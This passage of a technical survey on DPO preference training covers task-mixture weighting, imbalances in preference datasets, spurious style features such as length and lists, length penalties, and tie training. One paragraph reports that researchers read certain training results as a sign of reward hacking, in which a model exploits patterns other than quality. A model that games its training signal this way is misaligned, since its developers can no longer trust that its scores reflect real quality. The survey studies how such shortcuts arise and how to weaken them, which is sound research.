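Here *z* is a preference pair, 𝓛 is its DPO loss, 𝒟<sub>i</sub> is the dataset for task *i*, and α<sub>i</sub> is the weight on each of that task's pairs. Pooling all the data means setting every α<sub>i</sub> to 1, so a task's influence grows with the number of pairs it has. Setting α<sub>i</sub> to 1/|𝒟<sub>i</sub>|, where |𝒟<sub>i</sub>| is the number of pairs in task *i*, gives every task the same total weight. A developer can also discard pairs from the larger tasks until every task has the same number.

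| Scheme | Conversation pairs used | Mathematics pairs used | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool everything | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% and 10% |
| Equal counts, by discarding | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% and 50% |
| Equal loss weights | 9,000 | 1,000, each counted nine times | 50% and 50% |
| Adaptive weights | 9,000 | 1,000 | Changes during training |

Using the same number of pairs from each task discards data, while giving each task equal weight in the loss makes the model depend heavily on the few pairs in small tasks, including any mislabelled ones. Drawing each training example from a randomly picked task has the same objective on average as equal loss weights. None of these schemes guarantees that tasks have equal influence, because DPO's gradient is smaller on pairs that the model already orders correctly. Equal counts also don't fully protect a model that can't express the true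 preferences, as Gopalan and colleagues showed with their three-response example.

Corrado and colleagues object that equal weights can devote too much training to easy tasks. They instead give more weight to whichever task the model can still improve on most. Raw loss is a poor measure of how much it can improve. If annotators split 60 to 40 on every pair in a task, the average loss can't fall below 0.67 unless the model memorises individual labels, whereas with a 95 to 5 split it can fall to 0.20. A method that always trained on the task with the highest loss would keep choosing the 60 to 40 task long after the model had nothing left to learn from it.

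AutoMixAlign therefore begins by training a separate specialist model, θ<sub>i</sub>, on each task. It then trains one general model to get as close as possible to all of the specialists:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{i}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_i|}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{D}_i}\max\{\mathcal{L}(\theta,z)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_i,z),\,0\}$$

The difference inside the braces is the excess loss, the amount by which the general model does worse than the specialist on that pair. The inner maximum clips it at zero, so a pair stops affecting training once the general model matches the specialist on it.

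In the reweighting version of the algorithm, each training step samples equally from all tasks, computes the average clipped excess loss *E<sub>i</sub>* for each, and updates the weights:

$$q_i \leftarrow \frac{q_i\,e^{E_i}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{E_j}}, \qquad \alpha_i = (1-c)\,q_i + \frac{c}{k}$$

The constant *c*, 0.1 in the experiments, keeps every task's weight above a minimum. If three tasks start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, one step moves the weights to 38%, 32% and 29%. Ten steps with the same excess losses would move them to 79%, 14% and 7%. A resampling version draws pairs from each task with probability equal to the task's weight, which avoids computing gradients for pairs with little weight. It also divides *E<sub>i</sub>* by *q<sub>i</sub>* in the update, since a task with a low weight appears in fewer batches.

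Corrado and colleagues prove that the resampling version converges at a rate of 1/√*T* over *T* steps. The proof covers convex problems and uses plain losses instead of excess losses, so it doesn't guarantee convergence for a language model. The whole procedure takes about twice as many training steps as ordinary DPO.

### What adaptive weights achieved

The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on three combinations of datasets. For each combination, the table gives the average score on the benchmarks that apply to it, drawn from tests of following instructions, general helpfulness, coding and avoiding toxic output.

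| Method | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 36.08 | 31.85 | 39.18 |
| DPO on pooled data | 35.14 | 49.37 | 50.95 |
| DPO with equal sampling | 35.47 | 53.21 | 44.96 |
| Average of the specialists' parameters | 39.43 | 50.51 | 51.50 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 41.75 | 53.50 | 54.38 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 40.19 | 53.81 | 53.18 |

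Equal sampling scored almost 4 points higher than pooling in the second combination but 6 points lower in the third. In the third, it raised the instruction-following score from 38.6 to 47.5, but the score on the coding benchmark MBPP dropped from 50.0 to 27.7, far below the starting model's score. Equal sampling is therefore not a safe default. AutoMixAlign's reported gain of "up to 9.42%" is the 9.42-point gap between reweighting and equal sampling in the third combination. The gain over pooled DPO is 3.43 points.

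The adaptive weights were also only part of the reason for the gain. Corrado and colleagues tested variants of the reweighting algorithm on all three tasks, and together with ordinary equal sampling these separate the weights from the clipping:

| | Equal task weights | Adaptive task weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO loss | 44.96 | 52.61 |
| Clipped excess loss | 52.61 | 54.38 |

Either change alone recovers most of the difference. Fixing the weights at their average values from an adaptive run scored 54.09, nearly as good as adapting them throughout. Clipping probably helps because it limits how far training goes on any one pair. In an unclipped run with resampling, the general model went past the coding specialist within half a pass through the data, and its MBPP score ended up lower than before training. Some of the harm that seems to come from a bad mixture may therefore come from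 overtraining on one part of it.

Each score comes from a single trained model, so a gap of a point or less between methods is weak evidence that one is better. The equal-weight, clipped variants of the reweighting and resampling algorithms have essentially the same objective, yet they averaged 52.61 and 52.05 and differed by 4 points on one benchmark.

These experiments measured skills, not how often the models used lists or how long their answers were, although one helpfulness score adjusts for length. Adaptive weights may also not reduce a spurious habit, because each specialist learns whatever predicts the labels in its own dataset. If a chat specialist lowers its loss by favouring lists, the general model has to favour lists in chat to match it.

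The result also depends on what counts as a task. In another test, Corrado and colleagues combined 10,000 safety pairs with ten copies of the same 250 coding pairs, and treated each copy as a separate task. With 11 tasks, equal sampling draws only about 1,136 safety pairs in an epoch, and coding makes up ten elevenths of the training. The reweighting version, which samples this way, never exceeded 90% non-toxic responses, while the resampling version quickly came close to 100%. A developer who splits coding into ten programming languages but keeps safety as one task may not notice that equal sampling then gives coding the same extra weight.

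### What preference datasets contain

Published datasets are far from balanced. Wang and colleagues divide HelpSteer3-Preference into four subsets:

| Subset | Pairs | Share | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 46.0% | 1,734 characters |
| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% | 2,101 characters |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 19.9% | 1,157 characters |
| STEM | 4,918 | 12.2% | 1,700 characters |

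The subsets are also uneven internally. Python accounts for 38% of the code pairs, and Chinese for 30% of the multilingual pairs. The multilingual subset is defined by language, not task, so balancing the four subsets would not balance the task types.

*When Data is the Algorithm* used a language model to sort the prompts of several open datasets into 12 task categories. Requests for information were the largest category in each dataset, at 51% of HelpSteer, 49% of UltraFeedback, 38% of TuluDPO and 37% of ORPO. Mathematics was second overall, at 29% of ORPO and 17% of TuluDPO. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up 2% to 6%. The TuluDPO figures are uncertain because a table elsewhere in the paper lists 48.6% information requests and 5.3% mathematics for that dataset.

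Reward models trained on different subsets of HelpSteer3-Preference show how much the data's composition can matter for a spurious feature. Wang and colleagues tested them on RM-Bench, where each item has a correct response and an incorrect one. The longer or more heavily formatted response is the correct one in easy items and the incorrect one in hard items.

| Training subset | Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items |
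|---|---|---|
| Code | 94.0% | 52.2% |
| General, STEM and code | 92.1% | 71.1% |
| Multilingual | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| All four | 89.4% | 71.9% |

The model trained only on code did little better than guessing when style favored the wrong response. This is consistent with the code annotators' instructions to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. The multilingual pairs had a weaker style pattern and made up a fifth of the data, but adding them to the other three subsets raised accuracy on hard items by less than a point, too little to offset the pattern in the rest. The comparison can't isolate the effect of task type, because a different contractor labelled the multilingual pairs and some of their prompts came from a different source. The results are also for separate reward models, although these train on pairs with a loss very similar to DPO's.

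### How much of UltraMix's gain comes from the task mix

UltraMix is the most direct attempt to improve a DPO dataset by adjusting its tasks. *When Data is the Algorithm* assembled it from five open datasets in three stages.

1. The developers kept pairs with a well-written prompt that was not very easy, and whose chosen response scored higher than the rejected one on a separate reward model. They also removed duplicates and pairs with low-scoring chosen responses. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets.
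2. They added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, again requiring the reward model to agree with the label.
3. They added 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with high-scoring chosen responses, and accepted prompts of average quality.

The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks:

| Training data | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO, about 270,000 pairs | 53.96 | 59.56 |
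| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final version also beat TuluDPO on six other models, and the gains across all eight ranged from 1.1 to 2.5 points. UltraMix therefore works as a recipe on these benchmarks, although it is harder to tell why.

The first stage changed the filtering, the source datasets and the size together, and moved the average by 0.2 points for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen. Fewer but cleaner pairs did about as well as the full TuluDPO. The second stage changed the task mix but also enlarged the dataset by 10%, and scores improved on more than the tasks it added. Llama gained 2.5 points on HumanEval, but also 2.4 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The third stage is the closest to a test of the task mix, since it added only 1.6% more pairs and raised the averages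 by 0.7 and 0.4 points. But those pairs had unusually high rewards, and no comparison run used 3,000 pairs with equally high rewards from random tasks.

The published task shares add to the problem because they don't match the reported additions to the data. In the first version, mathematics and coding together make up 42% of the pairs. Adding 17,000 pairs of those two kinds should raise that to about 47%, but the reported share falls to 37%. In the third stage, the share of information requests rises from 33.4% to 38.7%, which would require about 11,000 new pairs, but the developers added only 3,000. The shares may refer to only part of each dataset. As published, they can't show how the mix changed or how much the change helped.

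A cleaner experiment would hold the filter and the number of pairs fixed and vary only the proportions. The paper does report that filtering by quality, task or reward alone was not enough and that combining all three worked best, which suggests that they interact.

### Patterns that cancel in the total

Balancing can also hide a pattern without removing it. Take a dataset with equal numbers of coding and mathematics pairs, where exactly one response in each pair has a list:

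| Task type | Lists win | Optimal margin for a list | Change in the odds of a list at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 1.39 | Multiplied by about a million |
| Mathematics | 20% | −1.39 | Divided by about a million |
| Both together | 50% | 0 | None |

The last row describes a model that must treat lists the same way in both tasks. A language model does not have to, because it reads the prompt and can easily tell a coding question from a mathematics question. It can lower its loss by learning both patterns, in which case the other two rows describe its behavior.

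The same thing happens with the log-linear policy. Let *s* be 1 if only the chosen response has a list and −1 if only the rejected one does, and let *t* be 1 for coding and −1 for mathematics. The average of *s* is 0.6 in coding, −0.6 in mathematics and zero overall, so the first training step does not change a general weight on lists. But the average of *s* × *t* is 0.6. If the policy also has a feature for the combination of list and task, the first step raises that feature's weight as much as it would raise the general weight if lists won 80% of pairs in both tasks.

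A pattern that is strong in one task type can be hard to see in the overall figures, even if no other task type has the opposite pattern. Wang and colleagues criticise RewardBench, an older test for reward models, because the correct solutions in its mathematics items put the answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect ones put it after a heading. If mathematics made up a tenth of a training set's pairs, all of them had this flaw, and the box never appeared elsewhere, the box would have a single-feature accuracy of 100% within mathematics but only 55% overall.

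Developers therefore need to calculate single-feature accuracy within each task type, which requires enough data for each type. With 100 pairs that differ in a feature, the share of pairs in which it is preferred can be off by 10 percentage points by chance. Checking 11 style features in 12 task categories means 132 comparisons, and about seven would look significant at the usual 5% level even if no feature had any effect. A real difference between tasks isn't always a fault in the data. If lists make coding answers easier to follow but make proofs harder to follow, the model should learn both patterns.

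### One pair of models

A dataset's responses can be unbalanced as well as its prompts. Under the size rule from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, whatever distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one also predicts the label. Curci and colleagues work out how strongly. Let *p<sub>c</sub>* be the share of the larger model's responses that have some feature, such as a list, and *p<sub>r</sub>* the share of the smaller model's. The feature's accuracy, counted in whichever direction gives at least 50%, is

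$$A(f) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

If the larger model uses lists in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 20%, lists alone identify the chosen response 80% of the time.

The proof assumes that the two models write independently, but the formula holds without that assumption. The share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, minus the share in which only the rejected one does, always equals *p<sub>c</sub>* − *p<sub>r</sub>*. The formula therefore applies to any preference dataset if *p<sub>c</sub>* and *p<sub>r</sub>* are the rates among chosen and rejected responses. In the invented set of ten pairs used earlier to define single-feature accuracy, four chosen responses and two rejected ones had lists, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%, as before. Under the size rule in particular, the gap comes directly from how often each model uses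 the feature, whether or not anyone prefers it, and collecting more pairs from the same models won't shrink it.

Within a task type *D*, the same formula applies to the rates for that task:

$$A(f\mid D) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c(D) - p_r(D)\rvert$$

The coding and mathematics example could arise this way. If the larger model uses lists in 80% of coding answers and 20% of mathematics answers, and the smaller model does the reverse, each uses lists half the time overall. The total accuracy is 50%, but the accuracy within each task is 80%.

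To test the effect on training, Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Several models had written the original responses, and an LLM judge had ranked them. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models, always labeling the larger model's response as preferred. For each of five pairs, they measured how much DPO changed the average score on four benchmarks from its starting value of 38.75.

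| Source of the responses | Chosen response longer | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, several models and a judge | 55% | +4.80 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion over 0.6 billion | 81% | +0.67 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion over 0.6 billion | 82% | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion over 1 billion | 44% | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion over 9 billion | 87% | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion over 1 billion | 48% | −0.88 |
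| Average of the five single pairs | | −0.14 |

Length can't be the whole explanation. The two OLMo pairs have almost no length pattern and still did worse than the Qwen pairs. The training also used the version of the loss that divides by response length.

The original data also worked better than data from a single pair of Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, on six other models with up to 8 billion parameters. All six improved with the original data, and three got worse with data from the Qwen3 pair. But a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gained more from the Gemma pair's data (0.80 points) than from the original data (0.52 points).

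### Can style alone identify the chosen response?

Curci and colleagues then looked for patterns other than length. They described each response to grade-school math problems by 11 formatting features, such as boxed answers, bold text and numbered lists, and trained a logistic regression to separate chosen responses from rejected ones. The probability that it ranked a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one was 83% for one of the OLMo pairs and 100% for another pair of models, which they picked to show how extreme the problem can become.

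Those figures show that style can identify the chosen response, but not that DPO relied on style. It is also unclear whether all 11 features are spurious. Curci and colleagues argue that if a task required a marker, both responses would contain it, so it would not predict which one was chosen. That holds only if both models follow the instructions equally well. If a small model often omits the required answer format, its responses are worse in that respect, and the marker partly reflects quality.

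Curci and colleagues' evidence from training has a similar gap. Models trained on single-pair data gave the chosen response the higher implicit reward about 27 percentage points more often than models trained on the original data, without a matching gain on benchmarks. They take this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model improves on its training objective by exploiting something other than quality. Shortcuts would produce this result, but some difference would appear even without them, because single-pair labels are perfectly consistent while an LLM judge makes mistakes that no model can predict.

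Single-pair data was also sensitive to the training settings. Learning rates that suited the original data often damaged the model, so Curci and colleagues extended their search to much smaller ones. An average change close to zero may partly reflect runs that barely altered the model.

### Adding more models

If the trouble is a fixed gap between two models, drawing responses from more models should reduce it. Averaged over the dataset, the formula becomes

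$$A(f) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lvert\,\mathbb{E}_i[\Delta_i]\,\big\rvert$$

where Δ<sub>i</sub> is the gap between the models that wrote pair *i*. With three equally common combinations of models and gaps of 0.6, −0.2 and −0.4, the average is zero and the feature becomes uninformative overall. With gaps of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.3 and accuracy is still 65%. Variety helps only when the models' habits point in different directions. If stronger models generally write longer answers, adding more of them won't remove the length pattern, as Curci and colleagues acknowledge.

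They tested this without a judge. In one version, they drew the responses from seven of the eight models in their earlier pairs. In another, they sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark performance and always chose the response from the higher tier. The table shows the change in average score across seven benchmarks.

| Trained model | Average single pair | Seven models | Nine models | Original data with a judge |
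|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The nine-model version beat the average single pair for three of the four models. Much of the gain came from IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, where those three improved by 6 to 9 points. Without IFEval, only two of the four did better than with single pairs. IFEval was also one of the three benchmarks used to sort the nine models, so the chosen responses tended to come from models that were good at it. This could raise the IFEval score for reasons unrelated to variety, although it doesn't leak any test questions.

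The seven-model version is a fairer test because it adds no new models. It beat the average single pair by 0.2 to 0.4 points for three models and did negligibly worse for the fourth. Variety among the generators seems to help a little, but most of the original data's advantage remains unexplained. The judge is a likely explanation, because it can choose the smaller model's response when that response is better, which breaks the link between a model's style and the label.

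### Evidence in favour of the size rule

Other work is more favourable to the size rule. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* found that pairs from two models could produce gains comparable to those from judged data. The chosen responses didn't have to come from a model stronger than the one in training, as long as they were sufficiently better than the rejected ones. The Olmo 3 developers then used the rule on a much larger scale, and their reasoning model improved with the same combination of Qwen3 models that gave the small OLMo 2 model only 0.67 points. They also found that judged pairs and size-rule pairs complemented each other.

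Several differences could reconcile these results. Curci and colleagues switched off the generators' reasoning mode, so their pairs contain no long chains of reasoning for a model to learn from. They also sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model's output less varied and may make its stylistic habits more regular. The models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters, and a larger model may recognise correct answers more reliably and so rely less on style. Curci and colleagues expect the same mechanism at larger scales because their formulas don't depend on model size. But the formulas describe the data, and how much a model relies on a pattern in the data may well depend on its size.

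Mixing the two kinds of data also makes the habits of any one pair of models less predictive of the label. If half of a dataset comes from two models whose use of lists differs by 0.6, and lists don't predict the label in the judged half, the average gap falls to 0.3, and the accuracy of predicting the label from lists alone falls from 80% to 65%. Mixing wouldn't have helped with length in Olmo 3, because the chosen responses tended to be longer in both halves.

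## Weakening a pattern by changing the loss or adding pairs

If mixing data sources doesn't remove a pattern, a developer can change the DPO loss or add pairs in which the pattern doesn't predict the label. Length is the easiest pattern to correct in these ways, because anyone can count the tokens in the data and in the trained model's answers.

### How much longer the answers become

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained models with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. Chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogue data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. After ordinary DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long on average, and many were far longer than typical responses in the training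 data. A smaller β gave longer answers.

A rough calculation shows how a lead of 5% could double the length. Suppose length is the only feature the model can learn, the lengths in a pair vary independently with variance *V*, and chosen responses lead by ℓ tokens on average. The average squared difference is then about 2*V*, so the small-margin formula for the final weights gives a length weight of

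$$w = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\ell}{2V} = \frac{\ell}{\beta V}$$

Multiplying the reference model's probabilities by e<sup>*w* × length</sup> raises the average length by about *wV*, or ℓ/β, if the reference model's lengths also have variance *V*. In the dialogue data, where the lead ℓ is 3.9 tokens, the average length rises by about 8 tokens at β = 0.5, 39 at β = 0.1 and 78 at β = 0.05. The last of these increases doubles the average length.

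### A penalty for length

To counter this growth, Park and colleagues go back to the objective from which DPO is derived and subtract a charge of α for each token, where |*y*| is the number of tokens in a response:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\, d_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The best policy has the same form as before, with *r* − α|*y*| in place of *r*. Solving for the score now gives

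$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

The term in *Z*(*x*) cancels between the two responses, as it does in ordinary DPO, but the length term does not. With *m* for the ordinary margin, the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)$$

When the chosen response is longer, the added term already explains part of the preference, so the pair changes the model less. With α = 0.01 and a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the pair's weight in the first update is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. Training therefore depends more on pairs whose chosen response is shorter.

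For 256 prompts per task, GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the chosen responses in the datasets. At the same β, the penalty shortened the answers without a statistically significant change in win rate. This is a good result because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. A large β also keeps answers short, but it limits every other change. When Park and colleagues combined a smaller β with the penalty, they matched the average length of ordinary DPO at β = 0.5 and raised the win rate by almost 20% on dialogue and almost 15% on summaries. Those models had also moved further from the reference model, which suggests that the penalty limited length while allowing other improvements.

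However, the size of the penalty doesn't fit the single-feature calculation, which implies that a penalty of about 0.0007 per token would stop the growth in answer length on the dialogue data and that a much larger one would make answers very short. Park and colleagues used 0.01, and the answers were still slightly longer than before DPO. Training may have stopped well short of the optimum, or the labels may not be the only reason for the growth.

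The penalty also applies equally to padding and useful explanation. Some of the preference for length is a preference for information, so setting α too high will remove content that readers want.

### Sums over tokens

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a second cause. DPO computes a response's log-ratio by adding the log-ratios of its tokens, so a longer response has more terms in its sum. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01, regardless of its content. A chosen response of 200 tokens then has a log-ratio of 2.0, and a rejected one of 50 tokens has a log-ratio of 0.5. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.15, even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better.

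Their remedy, SamPO, randomly samples the same number of tokens from each response and sums only those tokens' log-ratios. The sample size is the length of the shorter response. They also consider averaging each response's log-ratios over its tokens, then multiplying both averages by the mean length of the two responses to restore the usual scale. They prefer sampling because averaging removes the variation among tokens.

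The table shows each correction applied to the example, first with the 200-token response chosen and then with the 50-token one. The input is the number inside σ in the loss, and the weight determines how strongly the pair affects the next update.

| Loss | Input, long response chosen | Weight | Input, short response chosen | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.15 | 0.46 | −0.15 | 0.54 |
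| Length penalty, α = 0.01 | 1.65 | 0.16 | −1.65 | 0.84 |
| Equal numbers of sampled tokens | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Averages over tokens, rescaled | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Lu and colleagues argue that when the sum overstates the reward of a long chosen response, the pair contributes more to training. In the first row, the pair's weight falls instead, because DPO gives less weight to pairs with a larger margin. The pair could still contribute more, though, because the gradient for the long response has 200 token terms instead of 50.

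To demonstrate the effect, they took two sets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. These sets can't separate the two causes, because length also predicts the label perfectly in both. A set in which the longer response won half the time would be a better test, since any remaining growth could not come from a simple preference for length in the labels.

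Lu and colleagues report that SamPO reduced verbosity and improved on DPO by 5% to 12% across models with 2.8, 8 and 13 billion parameters. SimPO, another method from 2024, also removes the sum over tokens. It uses a response's average log-probability instead and drops the reference model.

Large open recipes have since used the averaging approach. The Olmo 3 developers, for example, average with a β of 5 and don't rescale by the pair's average length. The loss then fixes the change per token, so it can amplify a preference about layout or tone much more in long answers than in short ones. If annotators split 60 to 40 between two 50-token responses, the ideal optimum multiplies the odds between them by about 58, as in ordinary DPO with β = 0.1. For two 500-token responses with the same split, it multiplies the odds by about 4 × 10¹⁷.

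Olmo 3's gains in mathematics came from the whole DPO stage, so they don't show how much dividing by length contributed. Dividing by length also doesn't correct the labels. If annotators prefer longer answers, a model can still fit their choices by becoming less likely to end a response early. Other patterns also remain, such as the stylistic habits in data from a single pair of models.

### Pairs of equal quality

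Corrections for length work because a developer can write length into the loss. There may be no simple formula for flattery or a particular model's phrasing, and developers may not have noticed some patterns. Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which leaves the loss unchanged and adds pairs whose two responses are equally good but differ in other ways. They pick at random which response in each added pair to label as chosen.

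Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss for a tie with margin *m* is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)$$

The loss on a tie is lowest at a margin of *m* = 0, where it equals 0.69, and it rises to 1.13 at a margin of 2 or −2. Its slope is ½ tanh(*m*/2), so training moves the margin toward zero whichever response the model favours. In the log-linear model, two equally good responses have the same quality features, so the margin on a tie comes entirely from spurious features. Training can move that margin toward zero only by changing the spurious weights.

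The effect on the final weights follows from the two averages that determine them. Random labels make the average feature difference zero, so ties add nothing to μ. They do add to Σ, but only in the entries for spurious features. If a share *t* of the pairs are ties, the weights settle where

$$\big[(1-t)\,\Sigma + t\,\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\big]\,w = \frac{2}{\beta}\,(1-t)\,\mu$$

Take one quality feature and one spurious feature, and let *v* be the average squared difference in the spurious feature among ties. Solving for the spurious weight and dividing by its value without ties gives

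$$\frac{w_s^{\text{mix}}}{w_s} = \frac{(1-t)\,S}{(1-t)\,S + t\,v}, \qquad S = \Sigma_{ss} - \frac{\Sigma_{cs}^2}{\Sigma_{cc}}$$

Here *S* is the part of the spurious feature's variation that quality doesn't predict. It can't exceed Σ<sub>ss</sub>, so replacing *S* with Σ<sub>ss</sub> gives an upper limit on the share of the spurious weight that remains. This is the limit in Moya and colleagues' reduction formula. With 25% ties and a variance ratio *v*/Σ<sub>ss</sub> of 5, the limit is 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25), so the spurious weight falls to at most 37.5% of its original value.

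| Share of ties | Limit when ties vary as much as ordinary pairs | Limit when ties have five times the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 64% |
| 25% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |

The formula also covers many spurious features if they all vary equally and independently, both in the ordinary pairs and in the ties. Moya and colleagues prove it under the extra condition that mixing in ties doesn't strengthen the force driving the spurious weights. Solving for the spurious weights first, as above, shows that this case doesn't need that condition, though it still needs small margins.

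In the two-feature example with a spurious lead of 0.4, *S* is 0.64. With 25% ties and a variance ratio of 5, the spurious weight falls from 0.156 to 0.043 (× 2/β), or 28% of its original value. The quality weight rises from 0.406 to 0.474 because less of the credit goes to the spurious feature. Adding ties therefore differs from increasing β, which would shrink every weight.

Training on ties, like training on any evenly split labels, pulls the model toward the reference model's odds. This can limit how much DPO strengthens a habit, but it doesn't remove one the reference model already has.

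### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested ties on a synthetic task with a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each prompt describes a traveller and two hotels and asks which hotel is better. A formula computes each hotel's true value from its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details, including the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, don't affect the value. In the training data, these details were always more impressive for the better hotel.

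To make the ties, they paired hotels of nearly equal value and gave one, picked at random, the most impressive details and the other the least impressive. They call these ties informative. In a weaker version, the slightly better hotel still had the better details. Ties made up 30% of the training pairs. The table shows how often each model picked the better hotel when the correlation between details and value was kept, removed or reversed.

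| Training | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| Non-informative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| 10% informative ties, 90% non-informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |

Informative ties recovered most of the lost accuracy without lowering accuracy on familiar data. When the correlation was removed, though, the weaker ties did almost as well. Much of the benefit came from random labels on nearly equal hotels, and the extreme contrast in details mattered mainly when the correlation was reversed.

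The model with informative ties did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, which seems odd but is probably due to how the tests were constructed. When the correlation is reversed, the gap in details between two hotels grows with the gap in value, so hotels that are close in value also have similar details. A model with a weak preference for impressive details would have smaller margins but would still rank most pairs correctly. When the correlation is removed, two hotels of nearly equal value can have very different details, so even a weak preference can decide the choice.

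In a further test with five random seeds, accuracy on reversed pairs rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when half of the training pairs were ties. About half of this gain was reached when ties made up 10% of the training pairs, which is about 560 ties added to 5,000 ordinary pairs.

The gains are large, but ties are unusually easy to build in this task because the experimenters know the exact value of every hotel and can change the irrelevant details at will. The model also only picks one of two options, so the results don't show how ties would change what a model writes in open conversation.

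### Choosing which ties to add

Some ties have hardly any effect on training. If a model already gives both responses the same implicit reward, the slope of the tie loss is zero and the pair changes nothing. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to pick a small number of useful ties from a larger pool.

They first train a model on the ordinary pairs alone and measure its reliance on spurious features as the average squared contribution of those features to the margin, *E*. Giving tie *j* a small weight in training lowers *E* at a rate proportional to

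$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)\,\big\langle \nabla E,\; K^{-1} d_j\big\rangle$$

where *N* is the number of ordinary pairs, *m<sub>j</sub>* is the model's margin on the tie and *d<sub>j</sub>* lists the differences in spurious features. The matrix *K* describes how strongly the original loss resists a change in the spurious weights once the quality weights have adjusted. The tanh factor measures how hard the tie pushes, and the bracket measures whether the push reduces the model's overall reliance. A tie can have a negative score, in which case adding it would increase *E*. For small changes the scores add up, so the best set of a given size contains the ties with the highest scores.

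Computing this score for a language model requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of *K*. *Selective Tie Learning* also proposes ranking ties by the absolute size of the margin, which takes less computation because it needs only the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to each response. If the differences between tied responses follow a bell-shaped distribution and vary in the same way as those in the ordinary pairs, the expected score is proportional to *m* tanh(*m*/2). A tie with a margin of 2 then has an expected score about 12 times that of a tie with a margin of 0.5.

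The language-model experiments used the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model and two tasks. The first was a new version of the hotel task. The second used pairs of a safe and an unsafe response, with the safe one always labelled chosen. The researchers inserted blue diamond emojis into these pairs, usually more into the safe response. They made ties by pairing a safe response that contained diamonds with the same text without them. The table shows accuracy when the correlation was reversed.

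| Task | 500 ties picked at random | 500 ties with the largest margins | Ties needed to beat 750 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 300 |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 500 |

On hotels, the ranking that is easier to compute did about as well as the full score, and on emojis it did better. The choice of ties matters less as more of the pool is used, and not at all once every tie is used.

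A model can score well on reversed pairs by learning to prefer fewer diamonds, which is still a shortcut. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore recommends checking accuracy on pairs where the feature carries no information. In its log-linear experiment, accuracy on such pairs was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 random ties and 80.2% with the 100 largest-margin ties, so selecting ties by margin reduced reliance on the shortcut in that setting.

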